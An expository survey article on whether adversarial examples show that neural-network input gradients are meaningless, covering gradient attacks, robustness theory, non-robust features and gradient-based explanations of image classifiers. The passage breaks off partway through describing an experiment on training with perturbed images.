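# Do adversarial examples show that the gradients of neural networks lack meaning?

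## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that people still give it the original label, but a neural network gives it a different one. Researchers have made adversarial examples for images, audio and text. The standard method uses the network's input gradient, which for an image measures how fast the network's output changes as each pixel value changes. Many methods for explaining a network's decisions start from a gradient of the same kind. Adversarial examples have led some people to doubt these explanations, because following the gradient produces a change that looks like static, which suggests that the gradient may be meaningless.

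The best-known adversarial example starts from a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though people cannot tell the two pictures apart. It labelled the added pattern on its own "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.

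### From pixels to gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, $x$ is a long list of pixel values (a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them). The network first computes a score for each class $i$, the logit $f_i(x)$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into confidences that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

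Because softmax exponentiates the logits, modest changes in them can overturn a confident prediction. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) gives an example with 1,000 classes. If one logit is 10 and the other 999 are 0, the leading class gets 95.7% confidence. Lowering its logit to 3.8 reduces its confidence to 4.3%. If one rival's logit also rises to 6.2, the rival gets 32.1% and the original class gets 2.9%.

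The loss measures how badly the network does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $\ell_y(x)=-\log p_y(x)$, which is near zero when the network is confident in $y$ and grows without limit as that confidence falls toward zero. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of some output with respect to each input value. Two versions matter here. The logit gradient, $\nabla_x f_i(x)$, concerns the score of a single class. The loss gradient, $\nabla_x \ell_y(x)$, sets the correct class against all its rivals, as a line of calculus shows:

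$$\nabla_x \ell_y(x)=\sum_j p_j(x)\,\nabla_x f_j(x)-\nabla_x f_y(x)$$

The gradients of the loss and the logits can differ sharply. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The confidences, losses and loss gradients therefore stay the same, while every logit gradient shifts by $\nabla_x g(x)$. The common attacks follow the loss gradient, but a large share of the work on explanations uses logit gradients, so "the gradient" is ambiguous unless we specify which one we mean.

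Local linearisation means replacing the network near one input by the linear function that best matches it there. For a small change $\delta$, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla_x f(x)^\top\delta$$

The expansion leaves out the curvature of $f$, which is described by the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and by higher-order terms. For a smooth function, the omitted terms shrink faster than $\delta$, so the approximation becomes arbitrarily accurate close enough to $x$. The distance within which it is accurate enough depends on the network and has to be measured.

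### Attacks and budgets

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker is allowed to make. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each value separately, so that $\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so that $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\epsilon$. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, an L2 budget of 1 lets an attacker change one value from black to white, or all 150,528 values by about 0.0026 each. An L-infinity budget of 0.007 rules out the single large change but lets the attacker change every value by 0.007, which gives a Euclidean length of about 2.7.

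The panda attack follows from the linearisation in one step. Replace the loss by its linear approximation, and the predicted rise is $\nabla_x\ell_y(x)^\top\delta$, a sum with one term for each pixel value. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker can maximise every term separately, by pushing each value the full distance $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell_y(x)\big)$$

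Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, so thousands of tiny effects can add up to a large one. This is the core of the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Taking the sign discards the size of each partial derivative, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. The static added to the panda therefore shows the gradient's signs, and the gradient itself would look different. Under an L2 budget, the best step under the linear approximation is the gradient rescaled to length $\epsilon$.

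An attacker who wants a particular wrong label $t$ lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising the loss for $y$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this targeted version as a single step of gradient descent, which gives $x'=x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell_t(x))$.

One step trusts the linearisation across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) trusts it only over short distances. The attacker takes a small step of size $\alpha$, moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, computes a new gradient there, and repeats:

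$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell_y(x^{k}))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ stands for the return to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They restarted it from random points inside the budget, up to 100,000 times for a single image, and the losses it reached were closely bunched, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used it as a defence. In adversarial training, the trainer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on the worst perturbed version of each input that an attack can find:

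$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\ \text{within budget}}\ \ell_y(x+\delta;\theta)\Big]$$

Researchers usually measure such a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simpler form of adversarial training on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, mixing ordinary images with gradient-sign ones. This raised robust accuracy from 10.6% to 82.1% against the one-step attack at an L-infinity budget of 0.25.

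The study of such attacks on deep networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), though others had already attacked spam filters and simpler classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the shortest change $r$, in Euclidean length, that would make the network assign $x+r$ a chosen label while keeping all pixel values in range. They made AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with different designs, and even networks trained on separate data. Random noise did far less damage. Networks still correctly labelled about half of the digits under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which people could hardly read, whereas adversarial changes around 0.06 in size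 reduced accuracy to zero.

### The inference under test

The pessimistic reading of these results has four steps:

1. A small step along the gradient flips the network's prediction.
2. People see nothing in that step that bears on the old label or the new one.
3. So the gradient direction has no meaning.
4. So explanations built from gradients, or from any local linearisation of the network, have no meaning either.

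Published versions usually contain only part of this. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, a 2021 conference paper, supplies material for step 2. It observes that one might hope the smallest edit that changes the label "bird" would alter the bird, but in practice the changes spread over the whole image. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* goes further and says that people may think they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned a "squiggly alien set" of images that leaves out many obvious birds. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) links attacks to explanations. Explanations often take the form of a linear model that simulates how the network will respond to small changes in its input, and raw input gradients are what many attacks use.

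Woods and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They trained a network to find lung nodules in chest X-rays and applied two explanation methods to it, LIME and Grad-CAM, which mark the regions of an image that supposedly mattered. Grad-CAM's heat map traced the high-contrast border of the nodule, where a person might expect a competent network to respond. They then computed an adversarial example for the same network and X-ray, and the altered pixels did not coincide with the marked region. They concluded that both methods rely on linearising a highly non-linear network, so "an imperceptible change in the input invalidates the entire explanation".

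A single X-ray is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. This argument also conflicts somewhat with step 3. Woods and colleagues treat the adversarial perturbation as the better guide to what the network responds to and fault the heat map for disagreeing with it, yet they computed that perturbation from gradients. Later in the same work, they present adversarial perturbations of more robust networks as explanations. They object to a linear summary of the network at a single input, and someone could accept that objection without believing that gradients carry no information.

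### Three senses of "meaning"

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "meaning". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, found a similar confusion over "semantics" in deep learning. Some researchers use it for internal representations that match human concepts, and others use it for any internal representation. For gradients, three senses of "meaning" need separating.

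A direction in input space is **recognisable** if people can see what it has to do with the object or class concerned.

It is **predictive** if it forecasts the label on new data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines this sense formally for two classes, with labels $y=\pm1$. A feature is any function $\phi(x)$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]\ge\rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature. These definitions do not refer to human eyesight. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether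 people would use non-robust features in their own categories if they could recognise them.

An explanation is **faithful** if it identifies what the model relies on. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) warn against judging an explanation by whether it picks out the features a person thinks should matter, because adversarial examples show that people and networks can reach answers in very different ways.

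A very simple model pulls these senses apart. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its score is $w^\top x+b$, so its logit gradient is the weight vector $w$ at every input and the local linearisation is exact everywhere. The weights are faithful, because apart from the constant $b$ the model contains nothing else. They are predictive too: the model gets only 1.6% of the digits wrong. But an attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.25 according to the signs of $w$ drives the error to 99%, on digits that people still read without difficulty. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the pattern of signs is not readily recognisable as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. (The remark concerns the signs that the attacker uses, and not the weights with their sizes intact.)

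Woods and colleagues judged the Grad-CAM map of the lung nodule unfaithful, although it was recognisable. A direction can also be faithful without being predictive. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and no feature of the data. The network responds to such a direction, but the direction does not predict anything about new images. Ilyas and colleagues allow for such cases in a footnote.

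### Which step needs which sense

Step 1, that a small move along the gradient flips the prediction, requires the gradient to describe the loss accurately over at least a short distance. The attacker uses the linearisation to forecast which change will raise the loss, and if a one-step attack succeeds, that forecast was correct. Mądry and colleagues found that as perturbations grow, they correlate less with the gradient at the original image, and some even point against it. A PGD attack that succeeds after many steps therefore reveals less about that first gradient than the one-step panda attack does.

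Step 2, that people see nothing relevant, is only about recognisability. Browne and Swift show how much this depends on the kind of input. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, for example that a bank would have granted a loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. A program computes one by searching for the smallest change to the input that changes the output, which is also the definition of an adversarial example. Browne and Swift attribute the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples to the inputs, because applicants understand what their income is, while the redness of one pixel means almost nothing to anyone.

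Step 3 is the part of the argument most open to objection. If "no meaning" means only that people cannot recognise the direction, step 3 repeats step 2. If it means that the direction is neither predictive nor faithful, step 3 needs support that step 2 does not give. The gradient at one image also does not necessarily show what the network has learned in general. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that most images only partly activate a neuron's feature, so a gradient taken at one image can look fragmented and noisy even when the underlying feature is meaningful.

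Step 4 depends mainly on faithfulness, since an explanation is supposed to describe what the model did. It also has to be readable, and these two demands can conflict. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that adjust an explanation until it looks sensible may hide features that a standard network uses. In their view, whether an explanation can be both readable and faithful depends on how the network was trained.

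### What each kind of evidence could settle

Researchers can use theory to establish where a trained network's gradient should point under stated assumptions, and whether a network with a sensible gradient could still be easy to fool. They can check whether perturbations contain predictive patterns by training a new network on perturbed images and testing it on ordinary ones. Perturbations that fool one network but not others can show that some attacks don't exploit such patterns. Comparing standard networks with adversarially trained ones can show which properties of gradients are general and which result from a particular way of training.

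Step 2 is a claim about human perception, so it needs to be tested with experiments on people. Studies of internal representations might explain how a network could have sensible features and still have a gradient that looks like noise, for instance because many features overlap in the same space.

The most direct test for step 4 is to plant a known cause and check whether an explanation locates it. Göpfert and colleagues did this by confining each attack to one region of a photograph. Researchers can also try to change an explanation while holding the prediction fixed, which measures how loosely the two are connected. Linear approximations inside language models can show how far any answer found with pixels also applies to words and internal components.

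## What theory says about where gradients point

Some classifiers are simple enough that theorists can write down the gradient, calculate how small a change flips the prediction, and check whether the gradient is predictive or faithful. Their results on these classifiers bear mainly on step 3 of the pessimistic argument, the inference that a direction has no meaning because people see nothing in it.

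### Many small weights

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear score, $s(x)=w^\top x+b$, whose gradient is the weight vector $w$ at every input. Their fast gradient sign method raises this score by

$$w^\top\big(\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. The budget $\epsilon$ stays the same however large the image is, but the change in the score grows in proportion to $n$.

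Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $n=3{,}072$. If the weights are equal in size and $w$ has length 1, each weight is about 0.018 in absolute value. With the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 of 8/255, or about 0.031, the sign perturbation moves the score by about 1.74. Random noise that shifts each value up or down by the same 0.031 typically moves the score by only 0.031, because most of the contributions cancel. The attack therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as the noise does, a ratio equal to the square root of 3,072. For an image with 150,528 values, the ratio is 388. This is one reason random noise did much less damage than adversarial changes in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

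Whether a shift of 1.74 flips a label depends on how much the score varies between images. If the input values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would also have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the attack would shift it by about seven standard deviations. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so the score's actual standard deviation depends on how $w$ lines up with those correlations.

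Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography," because a linear model responds only to the part of the input that lines up with its weights, even if other signals are much stronger. They argued that deep networks have the same problem because their designers choose nearly linear components that are easier to train, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As evidence, they cited the one-step attack, which made a convolutional network mislabel 87.15% of CIFAR-10 test images with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

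The calculation uses only the absolute sizes of the weights, so weights that detect a real pattern and random weights of the same sizes give the same result. The linear argument therefore explains why step 1 is true, but it has no bearing on whether the gradient is predictive.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Even untrained networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, so vulnerability alone is little evidence about what a network has learned. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for most such networks and most inputs $x$, following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ flips the sign of the output, where $d$ is the number of input values and logarithmic factors are omitted. For an input the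 size of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 1.8% of the input's length. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including tasks that some other classifier could solve without being easy to fool.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough for a network with a single hidden layer of $k$ neurons:

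$$f(x)=\frac{a_1\psi(w_1^\top x)+\cdots+a_k\psi(w_k^\top x)}{\sqrt k}$$

The $w_\ell$ are random vectors of length about 1, each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $\psi$ is the activation function. The proof compares three sizes, for inputs of length $\sqrt d$. The output is around 1 in absolute value. The gradient also has a length of around 1. The curvature, meaning the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives in absolute value, is at most around $1/\sqrt d$ for a smooth $\psi$. An output of 1 with a slope of 1 reaches zero after a distance of 1, provided the slope holds steady on the way, and a curvature of $1/\sqrt d$ changes the slope very little over that distance. The network is nearly linear over a region much larger than the attacker needs. (ReLU networks have no second derivative at their kinks, so Bubeck and colleagues handled them with a separate argument.)

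In experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, a gradient step flipped the output for all 10,000 samples once $d$ and $k$ both exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes. They also note that, for ReLU networks, a step along the fixed direction $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ would work in place of the gradient step. An untrained network can therefore have a universal perturbation, one that flips the output for many different inputs.

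*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to networks with more kinds of activation functions. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step also fools random convolutional networks, with a probability of at least 95%, if the activation function is smooth and the widths don't grow too much from layer to layer. They also explain why the distance $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ can hardly be made smaller. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed input, so a randomly oriented plane through the origin is usually about that far from the input and seldom much closer.

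A random network's gradient is not predictive, because the network has not been trained on any data. The attack still works because the gradient is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the output will respond. The panda picture alone therefore can't show whether GoogLeNet's gradient reflects anything the network learned. The ease of an attack is not evidence of hidden predictive patterns either.

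Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain adversarial examples by the shape of the region of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas natural photographs of one class varied along about 10. A region with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space comes close to every image, so a short step from any photograph reaches it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust. However, the dimension count is partly another measure of vulnerability, because if a short step turns any noise image into a confident "cat", the collected images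 will be almost as varied as the noise. The account also addresses only the distance to the wrong label, so it leaves open what the direction toward that label encodes.

### What training adds

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, object that trained networks are not random, so theorems about random weights cannot explain their adversarial examples. They analyse training instead. Their data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Cluster $j$ has a label $y_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a centre $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$, and the centres are nearly perpendicular to one another. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and learns by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many settings of the weights fit such data perfectly, and implicit bias is the tendency of training to end at some of these settings rather than others.

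Frei and colleagues proved that, once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow heads toward a network that labels new points correctly but is easy to fool. A much more robust network exists for the same data. It has one neuron per cluster, and flipping its prediction takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$. The trained network flips on almost every test point after a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ in the direction

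$$u=\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\,\mu_j$$

The attacker subtracts a small multiple of $u$ from positive points and adds it to negative ones. If each label has a fair share of the clusters, the same perturbation works for nearly all inputs and for every network that this training could converge to, so it is universal and transferable.

Frei and colleagues also proved that the sign of $u^\top x$ matches the label with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows. In this model, the direction that fools the network is therefore highly predictive on its own. The network is vulnerable because each input gets its score from its own cluster, while an attacker can push the input along all $k$ centres at once.

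Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, quantified the gap more precisely. They scaled the centres to length 1 and compared two classifiers. One averages the centres within each class, and a perturbation of about $1/\sqrt K$ flips it, where $K$ is the number of clusters, so 0.1 is enough with 100 clusters. The other responds to each centre separately and withstands perturbations up to about 0.71. Min and Vidal conjectured that ordinary ReLU training produces the averaging classifier. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of this for gradient descent on exactly perpendicular clusters, showing that each hidden neuron's weights become a nearly equal average of cluster centres. They also proved that training on cluster labels, instead of the two class labels, yields a network whose robustness is of the best possible order.

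Averaging could make a gradient hard to use as an explanation. Suppose the positive clusters were kinds of bird. At a photograph of a sparrow, an averaging network's gradient would add the centres for swans, penguins and other birds to the one for sparrows. People might recognise nothing in the sum, even though each centre is a real feature that the network responds to. Real images don't form perpendicular Gaussian clusters, and these theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, so experiments are needed to show how far image classifiers behave this way. An earlier result in the same line of work, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), covered only the training points.

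A recent sequel, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), found a different source of weakness in a network with two neurons and two training points, at $-1$ and $+1$ on a line. The most robust decision boundary lies at 0. Gradient descent approaches it, but the remaining error almost always shrinks only as fast as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the error left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total. Once each neuron has specialised in one of the two points, the network's input gradient has the correct sign at both, so its avoidable vulnerability comes entirely from the misplaced boundary.

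### An optimal classifier that is easy to fool

The clusters leave open the possibility that a better training method would cure the problem at no cost in accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model in which the most accurate classifier is itself easy to fool. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier predicts

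$$\hat y=\mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

The gradient of its score is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates vary independently, each weight is that coordinate's mean divided by its variance. So a coordinate that differs slightly but very reliably between the classes gets a large weight.

If the two classes have means of $\pm(1,\,0.1)$ and variances of 1 and 0.001, the weights are $1/1=1$ and $0.1/0.001=100$, so the gradient is $(1,100)$. The line joining the class means runs along $(1,0.1)$. The angle between them is about 84 degrees, so the gradient is nearly perpendicular to that line.

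A typical positive input, at the class mean, has a score of $1\times1+100\times0.1=11$. The gradient's length is about 100, so a step of 0.11 against it brings the score just below zero and flips the label. This step is small compared with the distance between the two class means, which is about 2. Almost all of the change is in the second coordinate, which moves from 0.1 to about $-0.01$. Yet the classifier is right 99.95% of the time, and no classifier can do better on this task.

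The step is small in Euclidean distance, at about a ninth of the first coordinate's standard deviation, but it is large relative to the second coordinate's standard deviation of 0.032, at 3.5 times that value. Ilyas and colleagues' Theorem 1 traces the vulnerability to this mismatch between the two measures. For a fixed total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction, so that the two measures agree.

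Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training against an L2-bounded attacker learns the same means as standard training but blends the covariance with the identity matrix, which reduces the influence of the second coordinate. They also proved that the worst-case angle between the gradient and the line joining the means is smaller for the robust classifier (Theorem 3). If the identity matrix replaced the covariance entirely, the weights in the example would be $(1,0.1)$ and the gradient would point exactly along that line. Accuracy would fall to 84.4%, but under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.11 this classifier would still get 81.6% right, while the optimal one would drop to 50%. The gradients of adversarially trained image networks change in a similar way and often look more like the relevant object.

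The example is a counterexample to step 3. The classifier is linear, so its gradient is faithful, and the gradient's direction is the most predictive one available. If people could perceive only the first coordinate, they would see nothing relevant in the attack. The example does not establish that image classifiers work this way. Ilyas and colleagues also describe distributions for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a fragile one.

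### The same symptom from a useless coordinate

The example produces the same behaviour for a different reason if we give every input a third coordinate and imperfect training leaves a weight of 100 on it. This coordinate has mean 0 and variance 0.0001 for both labels. It carries no information about the label, so its optimal weight is zero.

The third coordinate adds $100^2\times0.0001=1$ to the variance of the score, raising it from 11 to 12. Accuracy falls from 99.95% to 99.93%. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, the classifier would make seven or eight errors instead of four or five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But an attacker who changes only the third coordinate can change the classification of a typical input with a step just over 0.11.

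| Coordinate | Weight | Accuracy using it alone, with the best weight | Step along it that flips a typical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 84.1% | 11 |
| Second | 100 | 99.92% | 0.11 |
| Third | 100 | 50% | 0.11 |

The gradient is now $(1,100,100)$. Its second and third entries are equal, and both are faithful because the classifier responds to each coordinate, but only the second coordinate is predictive. The most efficient attack changes both coordinates equally and needs a step of only 0.078, so one perturbation can mix a real pattern with a meaningless quirk.

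The second coordinate is a non-robust feature, and attacks on the third are adversarial bugs. The difference is whether the coordinate predicts labels on new inputs, so telling the two causes apart requires data, not just an examination of this classifier at one input. Ilyas and colleagues use this difference in their experiments with training on perturbed images.

### Logit gradients are not unique

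Explanations that use logit gradients face a separate problem, because of Srinivas and Fleuret's point that a function $g(x)$ added to every logit changes those gradients but no prediction. The two-coordinate Gaussian classifier shows how misleading this can be. Its confidences come out correctly if the positive class has the logit $x_1+100x_2$ and the negative class has $-x_1-100x_2$. Now subtract $100x_2$ from both:

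$$f_+(x)=x_1,\qquad f_-(x)=-x_1-200x_2$$

The difference between the logits is still $2x_1+200x_2$, so all predictions and confidences are unchanged. But the positive logit's gradient has changed from $(1,100)$ to $(1,0)$. An explanation based on this gradient would attribute the positive label entirely to the first coordinate, even though nearly all of the classifier's accuracy comes from the second.

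The same trick works on any softmax network. Adding $g(x)=(v-\nabla_x f_i(x_0))^\top x$ to all the logits changes the gradient of class $i$'s logit at an input $x_0$ to $v$, which can be any vector, such as a picture of a teapot.

Attacks that follow the loss gradient are unaffected, since $g$ cancels out of that gradient. Adversarial examples therefore can't reveal whether someone has shifted the logits, and a network with no adversarial examples could still have arbitrary logit gradients. Explanations can avoid this ambiguity by using the gradient of the difference between two logits, or of the logarithm of a confidence.

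Srinivas and Fleuret consider loss gradients unreliable too. They argue that someone could add a fast, shallow ripple to the loss. A ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change a partial derivative by as much as 10. Such ripples are possible in principle, but a gradient dominated by them would approximate the loss only over distances of around 1/10,000, so one-step attacks with much larger perturbations would do little better than random noise. Those attacks succeed, which is evidence that ripples do not dominate the loss gradients of standard image networks. Srinivas and Fleuret also make the more practical point that when a network is very confident in the correct label, the loss gradient is close to zero, so slight noise left over from training can swamp it.

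### Logits as a density model

If training leaves $g$ free, it is puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary networks show any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation starts by reading the logits as a model of how common different inputs are:

$$p_\theta(x,\,y=i)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns this joint density back into the ordinary softmax confidences, so every softmax classifier contains such a model whether or not anyone intended it. If all classes are equally common, then

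$$\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x\mid y=i)=\nabla_x f_i(x)$$

On this reading, the logit gradient points toward inputs that are more typical of class $i$ under the implicit model. Adding $g$ to every logit changes the density that this model assigns to each input but not the odds between labels, which are all that standard training rewards.

A direction toward more typical inputs does not necessarily show what decides the label. If each logit in the Gaussian example matched the true log density of its class, the predictions would again be identical. But the positive logit's gradient would be zero at the mean of the positive class, where the density peaks, even though the classifier depends on both coordinates there.

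Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that logit gradients look structured because the implicit density resembles the real one, and they tested this by changing the resemblance. Score matching is a method for fitting a density through its gradient. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x)-\nabla_x\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big\|^2$$

The true density is unknown, but integration by parts rewrites the expression using only the model's own first and second derivatives. Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one the standard way, one with a score-matching term, one with a term meant to make the density fit worse ("anti-score-matching"), and one with a penalty on the length of the logit gradient.

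To check the implicit densities, they started from random inputs and followed each network's logit gradient uphill to generate images of chosen classes. A separately trained classifier then labelled the images.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images that the separate classifier labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
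| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The logit gradients followed the same pattern. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks had the gradients that looked most like the objects in the photographs, and the anti-score-matched network had the noisiest. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that each gradient ranked as least relevant with the image's mean value. Accuracy fell least when the rankings came from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks.

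These results fit the hypothesis, but the gradient-length penalty produced better samples than score matching did, even though it does not explicitly model the data. Srinivas and Fleuret left the reason to future work. The penalty might improve gradients in some other way that also improves the samples.

In a comparison that bears directly on faithfulness, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the standard network's input. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified expendable pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. Srinivas and Fleuret count this in favour of the more structured gradients. But another network's gradients are not computed from the standard network. They more likely succeed because they mark where the object is, and most classifiers rely on the object. Good performance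 on this test may therefore depend more on what is in the photographs than on how the network being explained works. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients where they can, and otherwise to use them only with score-matched or gradient-penalised networks.

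## Training on perturbed images: evidence for predictive patterns

In real photographs, the perturbations that fool a classifier might contain patterns that predict labels, like the second coordinate in the Gaussian example, or only quirks that predict nothing, like the third. Ilyas and colleagues tested this without anyone having to see the patterns. They trained a new network only on perturbed images whose labels look wrong to people, then measured how well it labelled ordinary images. If the perturbations contained nothing predictive, the new network should have done no better than guessing.

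### Defining a fragile feature

A useful feature $\phi$, as defined earlier, correlates with the label $y=\pm1$. It is also $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if enough of that correlation survives the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\ \text{within budget}}\ y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition even with $\gamma=0$, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

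For linear features there is a simple formula, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived. If $\phi(x)=a^\top x/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$, then under an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ the correlation after the attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{s}$$

In the Gaussian example, the second coordinate has a correlation of 0.95 with the label. A perturbation with a budget of 0.11 lowers this by 1.05, to about $-0.10$, so this coordinate is a non-robust feature. The first coordinate has a correlation of 0.71, which falls by only 0.08, so it is robust.

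Goh also found a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust. In the Gaussian example, adding 100 times the useless third coordinate to the first gives a feature with a correlation of 0.58 with the label, which an attacker can push far below zero. The third coordinate makes this feature fragile but adds nothing to its predictive power. A feature can therefore meet the definition even if its fragile part isn't predictive.

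### Relabelling images to match the attack

The main experiment on CIFAR-10 had five steps:

1. Train a standard network on the original images. Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
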